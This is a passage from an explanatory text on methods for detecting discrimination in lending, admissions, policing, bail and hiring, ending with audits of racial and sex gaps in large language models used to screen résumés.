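Lenders also consider things the mortgage data do not record, such as cash reserves. To check whether these differ by race, Bhutta and colleagues used the automated systems' recommendations. The systems were 1.5 percentage points more likely to turn down Black applicants than white applicants with the same recorded characteristics. Since the systems do not use race, the difference must come from other information about the applicants. For Hispanic and Asian applicants, the difference was close to zero.

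They then looked for signs that such information affected lenders' decisions. They measured each large lender's strictness by how often it denied white applicants, compared with how often other lenders denied white applicants with similar records. Suppose Black applicants tend to have smaller cash reserves than white applicants with similar records. A lender that requires large reserves from everyone will then have a larger unexplained racial gap than one that requires only small reserves, even if neither considers race.

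Among the 100 largest lenders, the stricter ones did have larger unexplained gaps. The correlation was 0.63 for Black applicants, 0.50 for Hispanic applicants and 0.65 for Asian applicants. The Black-white gap was 0.7 points in the least strict third of lenders and 3.8 points in the strictest third.

Bhutta and colleagues found no sign in credit scores or in the automated systems' decisions that stricter lenders had attracted weaker applicants. Among lenders whose loans they could follow, borrowers from the stricter ones were less likely to fall behind on payments, even when their recorded characteristics were similar. This suggests that the stricter lenders used relevant information missing from the data.

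Bhutta and colleagues conclude that missing factors explain at least part of the 2 points. The correlation is weaker evidence that missing factors explain all of it, because discrimination could produce the same pattern. If every lender denied Black applicants 1.25 times as often as similar white applicants, a lender that denied 4% of white applicants would have a gap of 1 point, and one that denied 16% would have a gap of 4 points.

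Some missing factors may reflect unequal treatment. Lenders often attributed the unexplained denials to incomplete applications or information they could not verify, especially for Hispanic and Asian applicants. That could happen if loan officers gave these applicants less help. In a survey of people who had obtained mortgages, Black borrowers were much more likely than similar white borrowers to report delays that forced them to redo paperwork. Controlling for complete paperwork could then hide some of the unequal treatment.

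Lewis-Faupel and Tenev (2024), in *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Mortgage Lending*, studied a wider range of mortgages from the same two years. They asked how strong a missing factor would have to be to account for the remaining differences in approval. Even one as closely related to race and to approval as the credit score would not be enough. Missing factors could still explain part of the gap, but it is less likely that a single one explains all of it. They do not treat the remaining gap as a measure of discrimination, since several missing factors could act together.

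The remaining gaps are larger when homeowners borrow against their homes. Conklin, Gerardi and Lambie-Hanson (2023), in *Can Everyone Tap into the Housing Piggy Bank?*, found that lenders denied 44% of Black applicants and 23% of white applicants for such loans between 2018 and 2021. Credit scores and debt relative to income accounted for nearly two-thirds of the difference. With further controls, the gap with white applicants was about 4 percentage points for Black and Asian applicants and about 3 for Hispanic applicants.

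Some of these loans involve less automation and more face-to-face contact than ordinary mortgages, which could leave more room for bias but may also lead lenders to use more unrecorded information. Conklin and colleagues tested for missing factors by splitting each lender's gap into explained and unexplained parts. They reasoned that where applicants of different races differ more in recorded characteristics, they probably differ more in unrecorded ones too. But lenders with large explained gaps did not tend to have much larger unexplained gaps, so missing factors are probably not the only cause.

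Conklin and colleagues also found larger unexplained Black-white gaps in areas with more racial hostility, as measured by internet searches. Bhutta and colleagues found the same pattern in the recommendations of automated systems that do not use race. The pattern may therefore reflect larger differences in unrecorded finances between Black and white applicants in those areas, rather than discrimination.

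### Harvard's personal rating

Admissions decisions are harder to analyse because colleges rely on judgements that can't be checked against an agreed outcome. In 2014 Students for Fair Admissions, a group opposed to racial preferences, sued Harvard, alleging among other things that it discriminated against Asian American applicants. The group's economist, Peter Arcidiacono, found that Asian American applicants were significantly less likely to be admitted than similar white applicants, while Harvard's economist, David Card, analysed the same admissions records and found no significant difference.

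A large part of the dispute concerned the personal rating, a score that admissions staff gave each applicant for qualities such as kindness, courage and leadership. Asian American applicants had stronger academic ratings than white applicants on average but weaker personal ratings. Arcidiacono believed that race had influenced the personal rating, so he left it out of his preferred model to avoid included-variable bias. Card included it to avoid omitted-variable bias, because it summarised information from essays, references and interviews that was missing from the other variables.

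Suppose a college gives high personal ratings to 50% of group A and 40% of group B, and admits 20% of applicants with high ratings and 5% of the rest. Overall, it admits 12.5% of A and 11% of B, but applicants with the same rating are admitted at the same rate in both groups. If the ratings are accurate and relevant, the overall gap of 1.5 points reflects a real difference between the groups in the qualities the college is looking for. If the two groups are equally strong and staff underrated B, the entire gap comes from unequal treatment.

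The experts also disagreed about whom to compare. Arcidiacono's main analysis left out recruited athletes, the children of alumni and staff, and applicants of special interest to the dean, all of whom had much higher chances of admission. Card included them and also controlled for parents' occupations. In a 2022 article, Arcidiacono and two co-authors estimated that Harvard would have admitted Asian Americans at a 19% higher rate without the penalty they found. Controlling for the personal rating reduced the estimated penalty by less than half, so the rating did not account for the whole disagreement.

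The trial judge ruled for Harvard in 2019. She accepted that Asian American applicants received lower personal ratings than otherwise similar white applicants, but she was not persuaded that Harvard had intentionally discriminated. For example, weaker references from teachers and school counsellors might explain part of the difference, although those references could themselves reflect bias at the schools.

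The Supreme Court overturned the result in 2023 on broader grounds. It ruled, as Jung and colleagues put it, that colleges could not explicitly consider race in admissions decisions, so it did not have to decide which regression was right. An auditor who finds a similar rating can report the conditional gap with and without adjusting for it, then investigate how staff assigned it, for example by asking other reviewers to rate the same files without knowing the applicants' race.

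## Using outcomes observed only for the people selected

An auditor who matches applicants on their records still does not know which of them were qualified. Some decision-makers do find out, but only for the people they select. A lender learns which borrowers repay, and a police officer learns whether a search finds anything. The auditor can also use these outcomes to calculate each group's success rate, the share of its selected members who turn out to be qualified.

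The employer in the earlier example selected 40% of group A and 24% of group B. Of the people it selected from group A, 90% were qualified. In group B, this success rate would be 70% if the employer treated the groups equally, 90% if the groups were equally qualified, and 33% if the employer favoured B. The success rates differ even though all three explanations fit the same selection rates.

Let h be a group's success rate. The share of the group that is both selected and qualified is sh, which must equal tq, and the share that is selected but unqualified is s(1 − h), which must equal f(1 − q). Therefore

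t = sh / q

f = s(1 − h) / (1 − q)

The auditor knows s and h, so the only missing number for each group is its qualification rate, q. Without q, success rates are easy to misread. In the example, when the groups are equally qualified, both have a success rate of 90%, but the employer selects 60% of A's qualified members and only 36% of B's.

### Becker's outcome test

Gary Becker proposed comparing success rates, a method called the outcome test. If a bank's Black borrowers repay more often than its white borrowers, the bank may be approving only the safest Black applicants. In police searches, bias against a group may instead lower its success rate. If searches of Black drivers find contraband less often than searches of white drivers, officers may be searching Black drivers on weaker evidence.

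The test avoids the omitted-variable bias that affects regression controls, because repayments reflect the quality of a bank's choices, whatever the bank knew about its applicants.

But Becker's reasoning applies only to people at the cut-off. If a bank requires a 50% chance of repayment from everyone, the weakest borrowers in each group have a 50% chance. The auditor sees only the average for all borrowers, most of whom are above the cut-off. One group may be further above it on average than the other. Researchers call this the problem of infra-marginality.

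Simoiu and colleagues illustrate this with police searches of drivers. Suppose each white driver has either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, each Black driver has either a 1% or a 50% chance, and officers can tell each driver's chance. If officers search everyone with at least a 10% chance, their searches succeed 75% of the time for white drivers and 50% of the time for Black drivers. The outcome test suggests discrimination against Black drivers, although the cut-off is the same for everyone. Officers who required a 60% chance for white drivers and 10% for Black drivers would search exactly the same people, so the same success rates are also consistent with a double standard.

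In 2001, Knowles and colleagues proposed a model that removes the problem. In the model, drivers carry contraband less often when they are more likely to be searched, and they adjust until the average success rate of searches equals the cut-off. Critics replied that real drivers don't know how likely they are to be searched.

### Combining success rates with selection rates

Gaebler and Goel give an example in which the outcome test is wrong but the selection rates give a reason to doubt it. A bank lends to everyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying. Among its borrowers, 71% of the blue group and 64% of the red group repay, so the outcome test suggests that the bank requires more from blue applicants. But the bank also approves blue applicants more often, which would be surprising if it were stricter with them.

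Gaebler and Goel's combined test therefore uses both comparisons. For the test to indicate that group B faced a higher cut-off than group A, B must have a lower selection rate and B's selected members must have a higher success rate. They prove that this conclusion is correct if the two groups' estimated probabilities satisfy a monotonicity condition.

Let R be the decision-maker's estimate of a person's probability of being qualified. The condition is that P(G = B | R = r), the share of people with estimate r who belong to B, only rises or only falls as r increases. Suppose B makes up 70% of applicants with a 20% chance of repaying, 50% of those with a 50% chance and 30% of those with an 80% chance. The share falls as the chance of repaying rises, so the condition holds. If the shares were 60%, 30% and 60%, the condition would fail. Economists call this the monotone likelihood ratio property.

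When the condition holds, the group with the lower qualification rate has no larger a share of its members above any cut-off than the other group does, and its members above that cut-off are no better qualified on average. The proof uses both facts. Suppose B has the lower selection rate and the higher success rate and, for the sake of argument, that B's cut-off is no higher than A's.

- If B has the lower qualification rate, its selected members would do no better than A's at a shared cut-off. Lowering B's cut-off would add weaker people and reduce its success rate. This contradicts B's higher success rate.
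- If B has the higher qualification rate, its selection rate would be at least as high as A's at a shared cut-off. Lowering B's cut-off would raise it further. This contradicts B's lower selection rate.

B's cut-off must therefore be higher than A's. The auditor can conclude this without knowing which group has the higher qualification rate.

| B's selection rate | B's success rate | Conclusion if the condition holds |
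|---|---|---|
| Lower than A's | Higher than A's | B faced a higher cut-off |
| Lower than A's | Lower than A's | None. B may be less qualified and face the same cut-off, a higher one or a lower one |
| Higher than A's | Higher than A's | None. B may be more qualified and face the same cut-off, a higher one or a lower one |
| Higher than A's | Lower than A's | A faced a higher cut-off |

In police searches, a group that officers search more often but with less success faced a lower cut-off, which is discrimination against it.

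The test can fail when one group is easier to assess. In Gaebler and Goel's counterexample, the bank uses the same 50% cut-off for both groups but lends to 50% of the red group and 38% of the blue group. Among its borrowers, 62% of the red group and 67% of the blue group repay, so both comparisons wrongly suggest a higher cut-off for blue applicants. The blue group's estimates are more spread out, so many blue applicants are very risky or very safe, while red applicants are concentrated in the middle. The same thing happens in the example where blue drivers faced the lower cut-off for a search but both tests pointed to discrimination against red drivers.

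Gaebler and Goel found that the condition held approximately in data on online loans, bail, police searches and law students' chances of passing the bar exam. Their risk estimates were also approximate because, for example, they knew about repayment only for people who had received loans. They then simulated decisions with many combinations of cut-offs for the two groups. When the combined test was conclusive, it was nearly always right, whereas the outcome test alone often identified the favoured group as the victim. The combined test was conclusive less often when qualification rates differed widely, because the cut-offs must then differ greatly for both comparisons to point in the same direction.

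They applied the test to 2.8 million stops that 56 California law enforcement agencies made in 2022. In 33 agencies, officers searched Black people more often than white people but found contraband in a smaller share of those searches. The same was true of Hispanic people in 32 agencies. Nearly all the other comparisons were inconclusive. The outcome test alone would have suggested discrimination against white people, relative to Black people, in about a third of the agencies.

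Gaebler and Goel describe the results as evidence of widespread discrimination. That is a reasonable reading if officers find it about equally hard to judge who is carrying contraband in each group, but search rates and success rates cannot confirm that they do. The analysis also includes only people the police had already stopped, so it leaves out any unfairness in whom they stop.

The test shows which group faces the higher cut-off, but not how much higher it is or whether the difference is intentional. Gaebler and Goel point out in the 2025 version that a bank might apply the same cut-off to every group but use scores that underestimate how often one group repays. The bank would then, in effect, be requiring more from that group, perhaps without knowing it.

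### Estimating the cut-offs with a model

Simoiu and colleagues' threshold test estimates the cut-offs themselves. For each racial group in each police department, it assumes that drivers' probabilities of carrying contraband follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 defined by two numbers, its average and one that determines its spread. The cut-off is a third unknown, but the police records give only the search rate and the success rate.

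Simoiu and colleagues make up for the missing information by using data from many departments. They assume that each curve combines an effect of the driver's race, which is the same in every department, with an effect of the department, which is the same for every race. For four racial groups in 100 departments, this reduces the number of unknowns from 1,200 to 606, which is fewer than the 800 search and success rates in the records. They then estimate the curves and cut-offs that best fit those rates.

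They applied the test to 4.5 million stops by North Carolina's 100 largest local police departments between 2009 and 2014.

| Drivers | Searched | Searches that found contraband | Estimated cut-off | 95% interval for the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% | 14–16% |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% | 3–10% |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% | 5–8% |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% | 11–16% |

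For Black and Hispanic drivers, the combined test would reach the same conclusion as the threshold test. For Asian drivers, the combined test would be inconclusive, because officers searched them less often than white drivers and those searches succeeded less often. The threshold test found similar cut-offs for Asian and white drivers.

The tests disagree more within departments. Police in Raleigh searched 4% of Black drivers and 2% of white drivers, and found contraband in 16% and 13% of those searches, respectively. The outcome test suggests discrimination against white drivers, and the combined test is inconclusive. The threshold test estimates a cut-off of 6% for Black drivers and 9% for white drivers. Under the model, searches of Black drivers succeeded more often despite the lower cut-off because officers could identify some Black drivers as very likely to have contraband. Simoiu and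 colleagues note that Raleigh officers were three times as likely to search Black drivers as white drivers on the grounds that they had seen suspected contraband, which supports this explanation.

The model reproduced the observed search and success rates closely, and the differences between groups persisted when the researchers simulated officers whose cut-offs varied from stop to stop. But different curves and cut-offs can produce identical rates, so a close fit cannot show that the estimated cut-offs are right. The estimates depend on the assumptions about the curves. Goel, who helped develop the threshold test, later joined Gaebler in describing it as sensitive to the exact form of the model. An auditor who uses the test should check whether the results hold under other plausible assumptions.

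### New York bail: estimating average risk

In their study of bail in New York City, Arnold and colleagues estimated each group's average risk, which supplies the missing q, rather than estimating cut-offs. They could then compare release rates for defendants who were alike in whether they would miss a court date or be rearrested if released. They analysed 595,186 cases from 2008 to 2013, heard by 268 judges.

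Their method relies on how the city assigns judges. Judges rotate between courtrooms and shifts, so defendants who arrive at the same court at the same time get a strict or lenient judge largely by chance. Recorded characteristics such as age and criminal history were almost unrelated to how lenient a defendant's judge was. After allowing for court and time, each judge therefore sees a similar mix of defendants.

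The second step uses the most lenient judges to estimate average risk. If a judge released nearly everyone, the misconduct rate among the people she released would be close to the average risk of all defendants, including those whom other judges would detain. No judge in New York was quite that lenient, so Arnold and colleagues plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released, separately for white and Black defendants. They fitted a line to each set of points and extended it to a release rate of 100%.

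The third step uses Bayes' rule to recover release rates by true risk. Let s be a group's release rate, m the misconduct rate among those released and μ the group's average risk. Then

release rate of people who would not commit misconduct = s(1 − m) / (1 − μ)

release rate of people who would commit misconduct = sm / μ

Suppose judges release 80% of group A and 70% of group B. Among those released, 20% of A and 22% of B commit misconduct. The estimated average risks among all defendants, released or not, are 25% for A and 30% for B. Of every 1,000 defendants in A, judges release 800, of whom 160 commit misconduct and 640 do not. An average risk of 25% means that 250 of the 1,000 would commit misconduct if released and 750 would not. Judges therefore release 640 of the 750 who would not commit misconduct and 160 of the 250 who would.

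| | Group A | Group B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All defendants released | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
| Released, of those who would not commit misconduct | 640 of 750 (85.3%) | 546 of 700 (78%) | 7.3 points |
| Released, of those who would commit misconduct | 160 of 250 (64%) | 154 of 300 (51.3%) | 12.7 points |

Arnold and colleagues combine the two differences into a single figure by weighting each by that type's share of all defendants. If the groups are the same size, 72.5% of all defendants would not commit misconduct and 27.5% would. The weighted gap is 0.725 × 7.3 + 0.275 × 12.7, or about 8.8 points. Differences in risk therefore account for only 1.2 of the original 10 points.

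The answer depends on the estimates of average risk. If B's average risk were 35% instead of 30%, the same calculation would give 6.9 points. Arnold and colleagues therefore extended the lines in three ways.

| Method of extending the line | Average risk, white defendants | Average risk, Black defendants | Release gap at equal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 33.8% | 40.0% | 5.4 points |
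| Quadratic curve | 31.9% | 39.4% | 5.4 points |
| Line fitted mainly to the most lenient judges | 34.6% | 43.6% | 4.2 points |

The original gap was 6.8 points after adjusting for court and time, so between 62% and 79% of it remains among equally risky defendants. Arnold and colleagues emphasise the lowest estimate, 4.2 points. Their counts for that estimate imply that judges released 85.5% of white defendants and 83.1% of Black defendants who would not have committed misconduct. Among those who would have, judges released 59.4% of white defendants and 52.4% of Black defendants. Much of the 4.2 points therefore comes from defendants who would have committed misconduct, whom judges released more often if they were white, although the separate estimates for defendants who would and would not have committed misconduct are imprecise.

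Several checks support the result. The researchers used the same method to estimate the average of a risk score that they could calculate for every defendant, and the estimates were close to the true averages. With white defendants' average risk at 34.6%, Black defendants' average risk would have to be 51.6% for the gap to disappear, a difference of 17 points instead of the estimated 9. The researchers also used data from judges who release about 90% of defendants to bound the gap without extrapolating, and found that it was between 4 and 7 points.

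### What the bail study shows about other tests

Adding controls for criminal history and the current charge to an ordinary regression reduced the 6.8-point gap to 5.2 points. This is higher than the 4.2-point estimate because the controls did not capture all the differences in risk. But the controls also hid some unequal treatment, a problem called included-variable bias. When Arnold and colleagues added the same controls to their own method, which already compares people with the same true risk, the gap fell from 4.2 points to 3.5. Some of the disadvantage at equal risk therefore operated through those recorded characteristics.

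The study also shows why a single cut-off would not guarantee equal treatment. In a more detailed model of judges' decisions, the riskiest white defendants judges would release had an average misconduct risk of 65%, compared with 58% for Black defendants. Judges were therefore stricter with Black defendants in Becker's sense. The researchers then simulated judges releasing more Black defendants until the two standards matched. The gap between equally risky defendants went from 4.7 points in favour of white defendants to 4.2 points in favour of Black defendants.

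The gap reversed because judges in the model had less precise information about Black defendants. Less precise information helps a group when most people are released. An outcome test that compared only defendants at the cut-off would have shown no discrimination in the simulated courts, even though equally risky people had different chances of release.

### Algorithms trained on selected people

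Developers train risk-assessment algorithms on defendants whom judges released, so they also lack outcomes for those who were detained. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2021) adapted the bail method to algorithms. It found that both a machine-learning model and a simpler regression discriminated against Black defendants, even though the training data did not include race.

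Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024), in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, explain how this can happen and propose a correction. Suppose biased policing has given Black defendants more past convictions than white defendants who are equally likely to commit misconduct. An algorithm that treats convictions as a sign of risk will then give those Black defendants higher scores. In the New York data, a conventional algorithm's scores were 2.5 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same misconduct potential.

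To remove the difference, the researchers estimated how much each input, such as past convictions, differed between Black and white defendants with the same misconduct potential. They subtracted that amount from the input and trained the algorithm on the adjusted data. Since nobody knows the misconduct potential of detained defendants, they used the lenient judges to estimate the averages and correlations they needed.

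The new algorithm removed the 2.5-point difference and reduced the average squared prediction error by 12.1%. Arnold and colleagues attribute the better predictions to the correction for missing outcomes, so there is no reason to expect the fairness adjustment alone to improve accuracy. The adjustment also uses race explicitly, which could expose its users to a different kind of legal claim.

### Without random assignment

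Many decision-makers have nothing like New York's rotating judges, but an auditor can still calculate what the observed outcomes imply under every possible assumption about the people rejected. In the example with release rates of 80% and 70%, judges detained 200 of every 1,000 defendants in A, and 160 of the 800 they released committed misconduct. A's average risk is therefore at least 16%, if none of the detained would have committed misconduct, and at most 36%, if all of them would have. For B the range is 15.4% to 45.4%. Across these possibilities, the gap in release rates between equally risky defendants in the two groups is between about 1 and 14 percentage points. This range excludes zero but is too wide to show whether the problem is small or severe.

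A narrower answer requires an assumption about the rejected people. The usual one is that outcomes are missing at random, meaning that selected and rejected people with the same recorded characteristics would have done equally well on average. This is doubtful for a judge, who also sees the defendant's behaviour in court. It is more plausible for software whose inputs are all on record, but software with a fixed cut-off rejects everyone with certain inputs, which leaves no selected people with the same inputs to compare them with.

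*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) shows that an auditor can sometimes do without the assumption. Its method can identify some algorithms that, whatever the missing outcomes are, could be made more accurate for both groups without widening the selection-rate gap. It can also construct a single better alternative. This could help a court that can measure a model's selection rates but not its accuracy. When outcomes are missing at random and every kind of person has some chance of selection, the method gives exact answers instead of ranges. The work is theoretical so far, and software and applications are in development.

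A lender can also collect the missing outcomes by approving some applicants it would normally reject. Valdrighi and colleagues designed an algorithm that does this while it learns. It predicts the outcomes of rejected applicants and estimates its errors from accepted applicants, giving more weight to those who resemble the rejected. It is also rewarded for accepting kinds of people on whom it has little data. In partly simulated tests, it was about as fair as an algorithm with access to every outcome.

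Valdrighi and colleagues also show how much a lender should allow for prediction errors. For example, if the gap in qualification rates estimated from predictions is at most 5 percentage points, and prediction errors distort it by at most 5 points, the true gap is at most 10 points. The lender still has to estimate that distortion, and the estimate will be unreliable if the lender has accepted few people like those it rejects.

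### When the recorded outcomes are biased

All these methods assume that the recorded outcome is the right one and that it means the same thing in every group. Finding contraband is fairly clear-cut, but a rearrest depends partly on the police. If officers are more likely to rearrest Black defendants for the same conduct, Arnold and colleagues overestimated Black defendants' risk and underestimated the unequal treatment. They found a similar gap when they counted only missed court dates, which depend less on policing, and a larger one, 6.8 points, when they counted only rearrests for violent crime.

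Performance reviews could mislead an employer in the same way. Suppose it hires 30% of male applicants and 20% of female applicants, and 80% of the men hired and 88% of the women hired do the job well. The combined test would suggest that women faced a higher cut-off. If managers overlook the good work of one in eight of the successful women, the women's recorded success rate falls to 77%. The test is then inconclusive, because the biased reviews have hidden the evidence that women faced a higher cut-off.

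An employer may have no agreed outcome to record. If it also uses the same software for every applicant, it cannot compare the software's decisions with those of a more lenient decision-maker. It could interview a random sample of the people the software rejected, but this would show only who impresses an interviewer. To learn how well the rejected applicants would have done the job, it would have to hire some of them.

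## Experiments that hold qualifications constant

An employer with no outcomes to record can still learn about its screening if someone sends it applications that are equally good by design. In a correspondence experiment, researchers write fictitious applications, randomly assign each one a signal of group membership, usually a name, and count how many get a reply. A selection-rate gap between the two sets of names is evidence that the names affected the employer's replies.

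If two groups are equally qualified, any gap in their selection rates comes entirely from unequal treatment. An auditor of real applicants has to assume that the groups are equally qualified, but random assignment makes them so, apart from chance. Suppose 600 of 1,000 résumés describe someone who could do the job, and a coin toss decides which résumés carry women's names. About 60% of the women's résumés and about 60% of the men's will then describe qualified people. The researchers don't need to know that percentage or which résumés describe qualified people. The coin toss is also unrelated to everything else in the application, so a factor missing from the researchers' records can't explain the gap, the way payment history might in lending.

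### Fictitious applicants and real employers

Most later experiments follow the design that Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) used in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* They answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago newspapers with fictitious résumés and randomly assigned each a white-sounding or African-American-sounding name. Résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks. According to NBER's *Employers' Replies to Racial Names*, applicants with white-sounding names had to send about 10 résumés to get one callback, while those with African-American-sounding names had to send about 15. The gap was similar across occupations, industries and employer sizes.

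Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, repeated the experiment on a scale that let them compare individual companies. They sent 83,643 applications to 108 large US firms, choosing up to 125 entry-level jobs at each firm, each in a different county. Most jobs received four pairs of applications, with one distinctively Black name and one distinctively white name in each pair. The researchers recorded whether the employer tried to contact the applicant within 30 days.

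Employers contacted 25.1% of the applicants with white names and 23.0% of those with Black names. The gap of 2.1 percentage points is far too large to be due to chance in a sample of this size, but the impact ratio is 0.92, which passes the four-fifths rule. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports that in the earlier experiment the gap was about 3.2 points and the callback rate for Black names was about 6.5%, which gives an impact ratio of about 0.67. The impact ratios differ much more than the percentage-point gaps do, mainly because employers replied much more often in the later experiment.

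The average is a poor guide to any one firm's behavior. With about 1,000 applications per firm, the usual formula gives a standard error of about 2.7 points for a single firm's gap, so the observed gaps would vary widely even if all firms behaved alike. After removing the variation due to chance, Kline and colleagues estimated that the firms' underlying racial gaps had a standard deviation of 1.9 points. The fifth of firms that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Using a method that limits false alarms to 5%, they identified 23 firms as discriminating against Black applicants.

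For sex, the average gap was close to zero, but the firms' gaps varied even more, with a standard deviation of 2.7 points. Some firms favoured men and others favoured women, so someone who pooled all the applications would have concluded that sex made no difference. Applicants whose graduation dates implied that they were over 40 were 0.6 points less likely to hear back.

### The same test on language models

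Employers now use large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to read résumés. The models are easier to test than employers because a researcher can submit the same résumé twice and change only the name.

Gao and colleagues did this with 14 models, using the names from the two earlier experiments and about 6,000 real job postings. Each model answered "yes" or "no" to whether it would advance the applicant to a phone screen, for 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in whether the name was Black or white. Only the pairs with different answers affect the gap. GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, answered "yes" for only the white name in 953 pairs and only the Black name in 443. Its gap is (953 − 443)/24,024, or 2.1 percentage points in favour of white names.

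Nine of the 13 models released since 2024 favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and the other four showed no clear gap. The table shows six of the 14 models. Positive figures mean the model favoured white or male names.

| Model | White minus Black | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.1 points | +1.9 points |
| Claude 3 Haiku | No clear gap | −5.8 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.0 points | −2.1 points |
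| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.4 points | No clear gap |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.7 points | −0.2 points |
| GPT-5.4-mini | No clear gap | No clear gap |

A small gap can hide many changed decisions. Llama-3.1-8B gave different answers in 3,643 pairs (15%), but its gap was only 3 points because most of the changes cancelled out. Some of those changes may be responses to a particular name rather than to race.

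In other experiments, too, recent models often favoured Black and female applicants. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, asked 29 models to choose between two candidates, 70,800 times each, across 177 occupations. The résumés explicitly stated each candidate's sex, race and disability status. After adjusting for differences in qualifications, models trained to be assistants chose women 13% more often than men and Black candidates 8% more often than white ones, but disabled candidates 6% less often than others. For an equally qualified man and woman, the 13% difference means that the models choose the woman about 53 times in 100.

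In a summary of earlier correspondence experiments that Wang and colleagues use for comparison, human employers gave 32% fewer positive responses to Black applicants, 41% fewer to disabled applicants and 4% more to women. Employers could contact both applicants or neither, while the models had to pick one of two, so the sizes of the gaps are only roughly comparable, but the race gap clearly runs in the opposite direction for the models.

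Two experiments found an advantage for men. In one of them, *Who Gets the Callback?*, Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025) asked several mid-sized open models whether to call back an equally qualified man or woman for each of 332,044 real job postings. Most tended to favour men, especially for better-paid jobs. Wang and colleagues found almost the opposite, that women's advantage grew as an occupation's wages rose.

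Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, asked models to estimate salaries rather than select candidates. They made 12 versions of each of 2,484 realistic résumés, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups, and gave them to five models under two sets of instructions. In all ten combinations of model and instructions, the average estimate was 1.0% to 2.8% higher for the male versions. Differences by race were less consistent.

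But the male and female versions also differed in wording. A man might be described as "decisive" and a woman as "empathetic", so the salary gap combines the effect of sex with the effect of those words. When Keita and colleagues separated the two effects on 300 résumés, a male name, title and pronouns raised the salary estimate in three of four models under one set of instructions and in one of four under the other. Where this effect was detectable, it made up about a third to three-fifths of the gap. An auditor who wants to isolate the effect of group membership should change only the words that signal the group.

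### Why the results differ

One explanation, suggested by Gao and colleagues, is that changes in post-training reversed the direction of the gaps after 2023. Post-training, also called alignment, is the further training that teaches a model to follow instructions and its developer's norms. Their own evidence for a change between generations is thin, since it includes only one model from 2023.

Wang and colleagues tested the explanation by comparing ten models before and after post-training. Their figures imply that post-training raised women's advantage from about 3% to 13% and Black candidates' advantage from about 2% to 10%, while the penalty for disabled candidates grew from about 3% to 8%. In the one model family with public training data, the safety examples that argued for equal treatment mentioned disability less often than sex or race, which might explain why disabled candidates did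 not benefit.

A similar comparison gave a weaker result for race. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) studied ten open models before and after post-training, with 121,600 choices per version. They changed one applicant's name and graduation year and recorded how often the model preferred that applicant to a fixed rival. The post-trained models tended to favour Black, female and younger applicants, but the average shift towards Black applicants came almost entirely from two models. The shift against older applicants appeared in eight of the ten. After post-training, all ten models preferred younger applicants, by 1 to 13 points.

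The prompt can affect the racial gap as much as the model does. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, used real résumés and told every model not to discriminate. With a simple prompt, four open models had racial gaps of at most about 2 points. Adding a company's name, location and a description of its culture raised one model's gap from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black applicants. Three leading commercial models developed gaps of 6 to 9 points in the same direction. Asking these models to reason before answering removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

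Karvonen and Marks suspected that the company's statements about diversity caused the gaps, so they deleted the statements, but gaps of similar size remained. One model changed its decision on 63 résumés when the researchers changed only the signal of race or sex, and none of its explanations mentioned race or sex.

These disagreements make it risky to apply a published result to an employer's own system. The model version, the instructions, the company information and the kind of answer requested could each change the size or direction of the gap, so an auditor needs to run the swap on the system as the employer uses it.

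### What a name signals

Parents' income and education differ between names, so an employer that responds to "Lakisha" may be responding partly to class as well as race or sex. Bertrand and Mullainathan found little evidence that employers were inferring class. Kline and colleagues tested for this by comparing first names within each combination of race and sex. If class mattered, employers should have treated some Black women's names better than others, but the differences between first names within these groups were no larger than chance could explain.

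That check would miss a belief about class that employers attach to all distinctively Black names. Kline and colleagues used about 500 full names for each combination of race and sex, which prevents a few unusual names from driving the result but cannot separate race from something that all the Black names share. The names are also deliberately distinctive. More than 90% of the people with each first name belong to one race, so the results may not apply to Black applicants with less distinctive names.

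Wang and colleagues avoided the problem by stating the group outright, but real résumés rarely do so, and a model may respond differently to an explicit label. A third approach is to signal the group through other details. Karvonen and Marks added membership of an alumni network from either a historically Black college or a mostly white one of similar standing in the same city. The models favoured applicants linked to the Black colleges. A college could also signal prestige, but the gap mostly disappeared when the researchers altered the parts of the models' internal calculations that represented race and sex, which they had located using separate examples. This suggests that the models were responding to race.

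### When one group seems more variable

The economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman raised a more technical objection in 1993. Employers care about qualities that a résumé leaves out, such as motivation. Even if an employer expects two groups to be equal in these qualities on average, it may expect one group to vary more. That difference alone can create a gap in selection rates between identical résumés, or hide a real penalty.

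Suppose an employer adds the value of the résumé to its impression of everything else and contacts applicants whose total is above a cut-off. The impressions follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of σ_A for group A and σ_B for group B. If the résumé alone falls short of the cut-off by k, and the employer deducts a penalty d from members of B, then

contact rate for A = Φ(−k/σ_A)

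contact rate for B = Φ(−(k + d)/σ_B)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

| Résumé | Penalty for B (d) | σ_A and σ_B | A contacted | B contacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (k = 1) | None | 1 and 0.8 | 15.9% | 10.6% |
| Strong (k = −1) | None | 1 and 0.8 | 84.1% | 89.4% |
| Weak (k = 1) | 0.25 | 1 and 1.25 | 15.9% | 15.9% |

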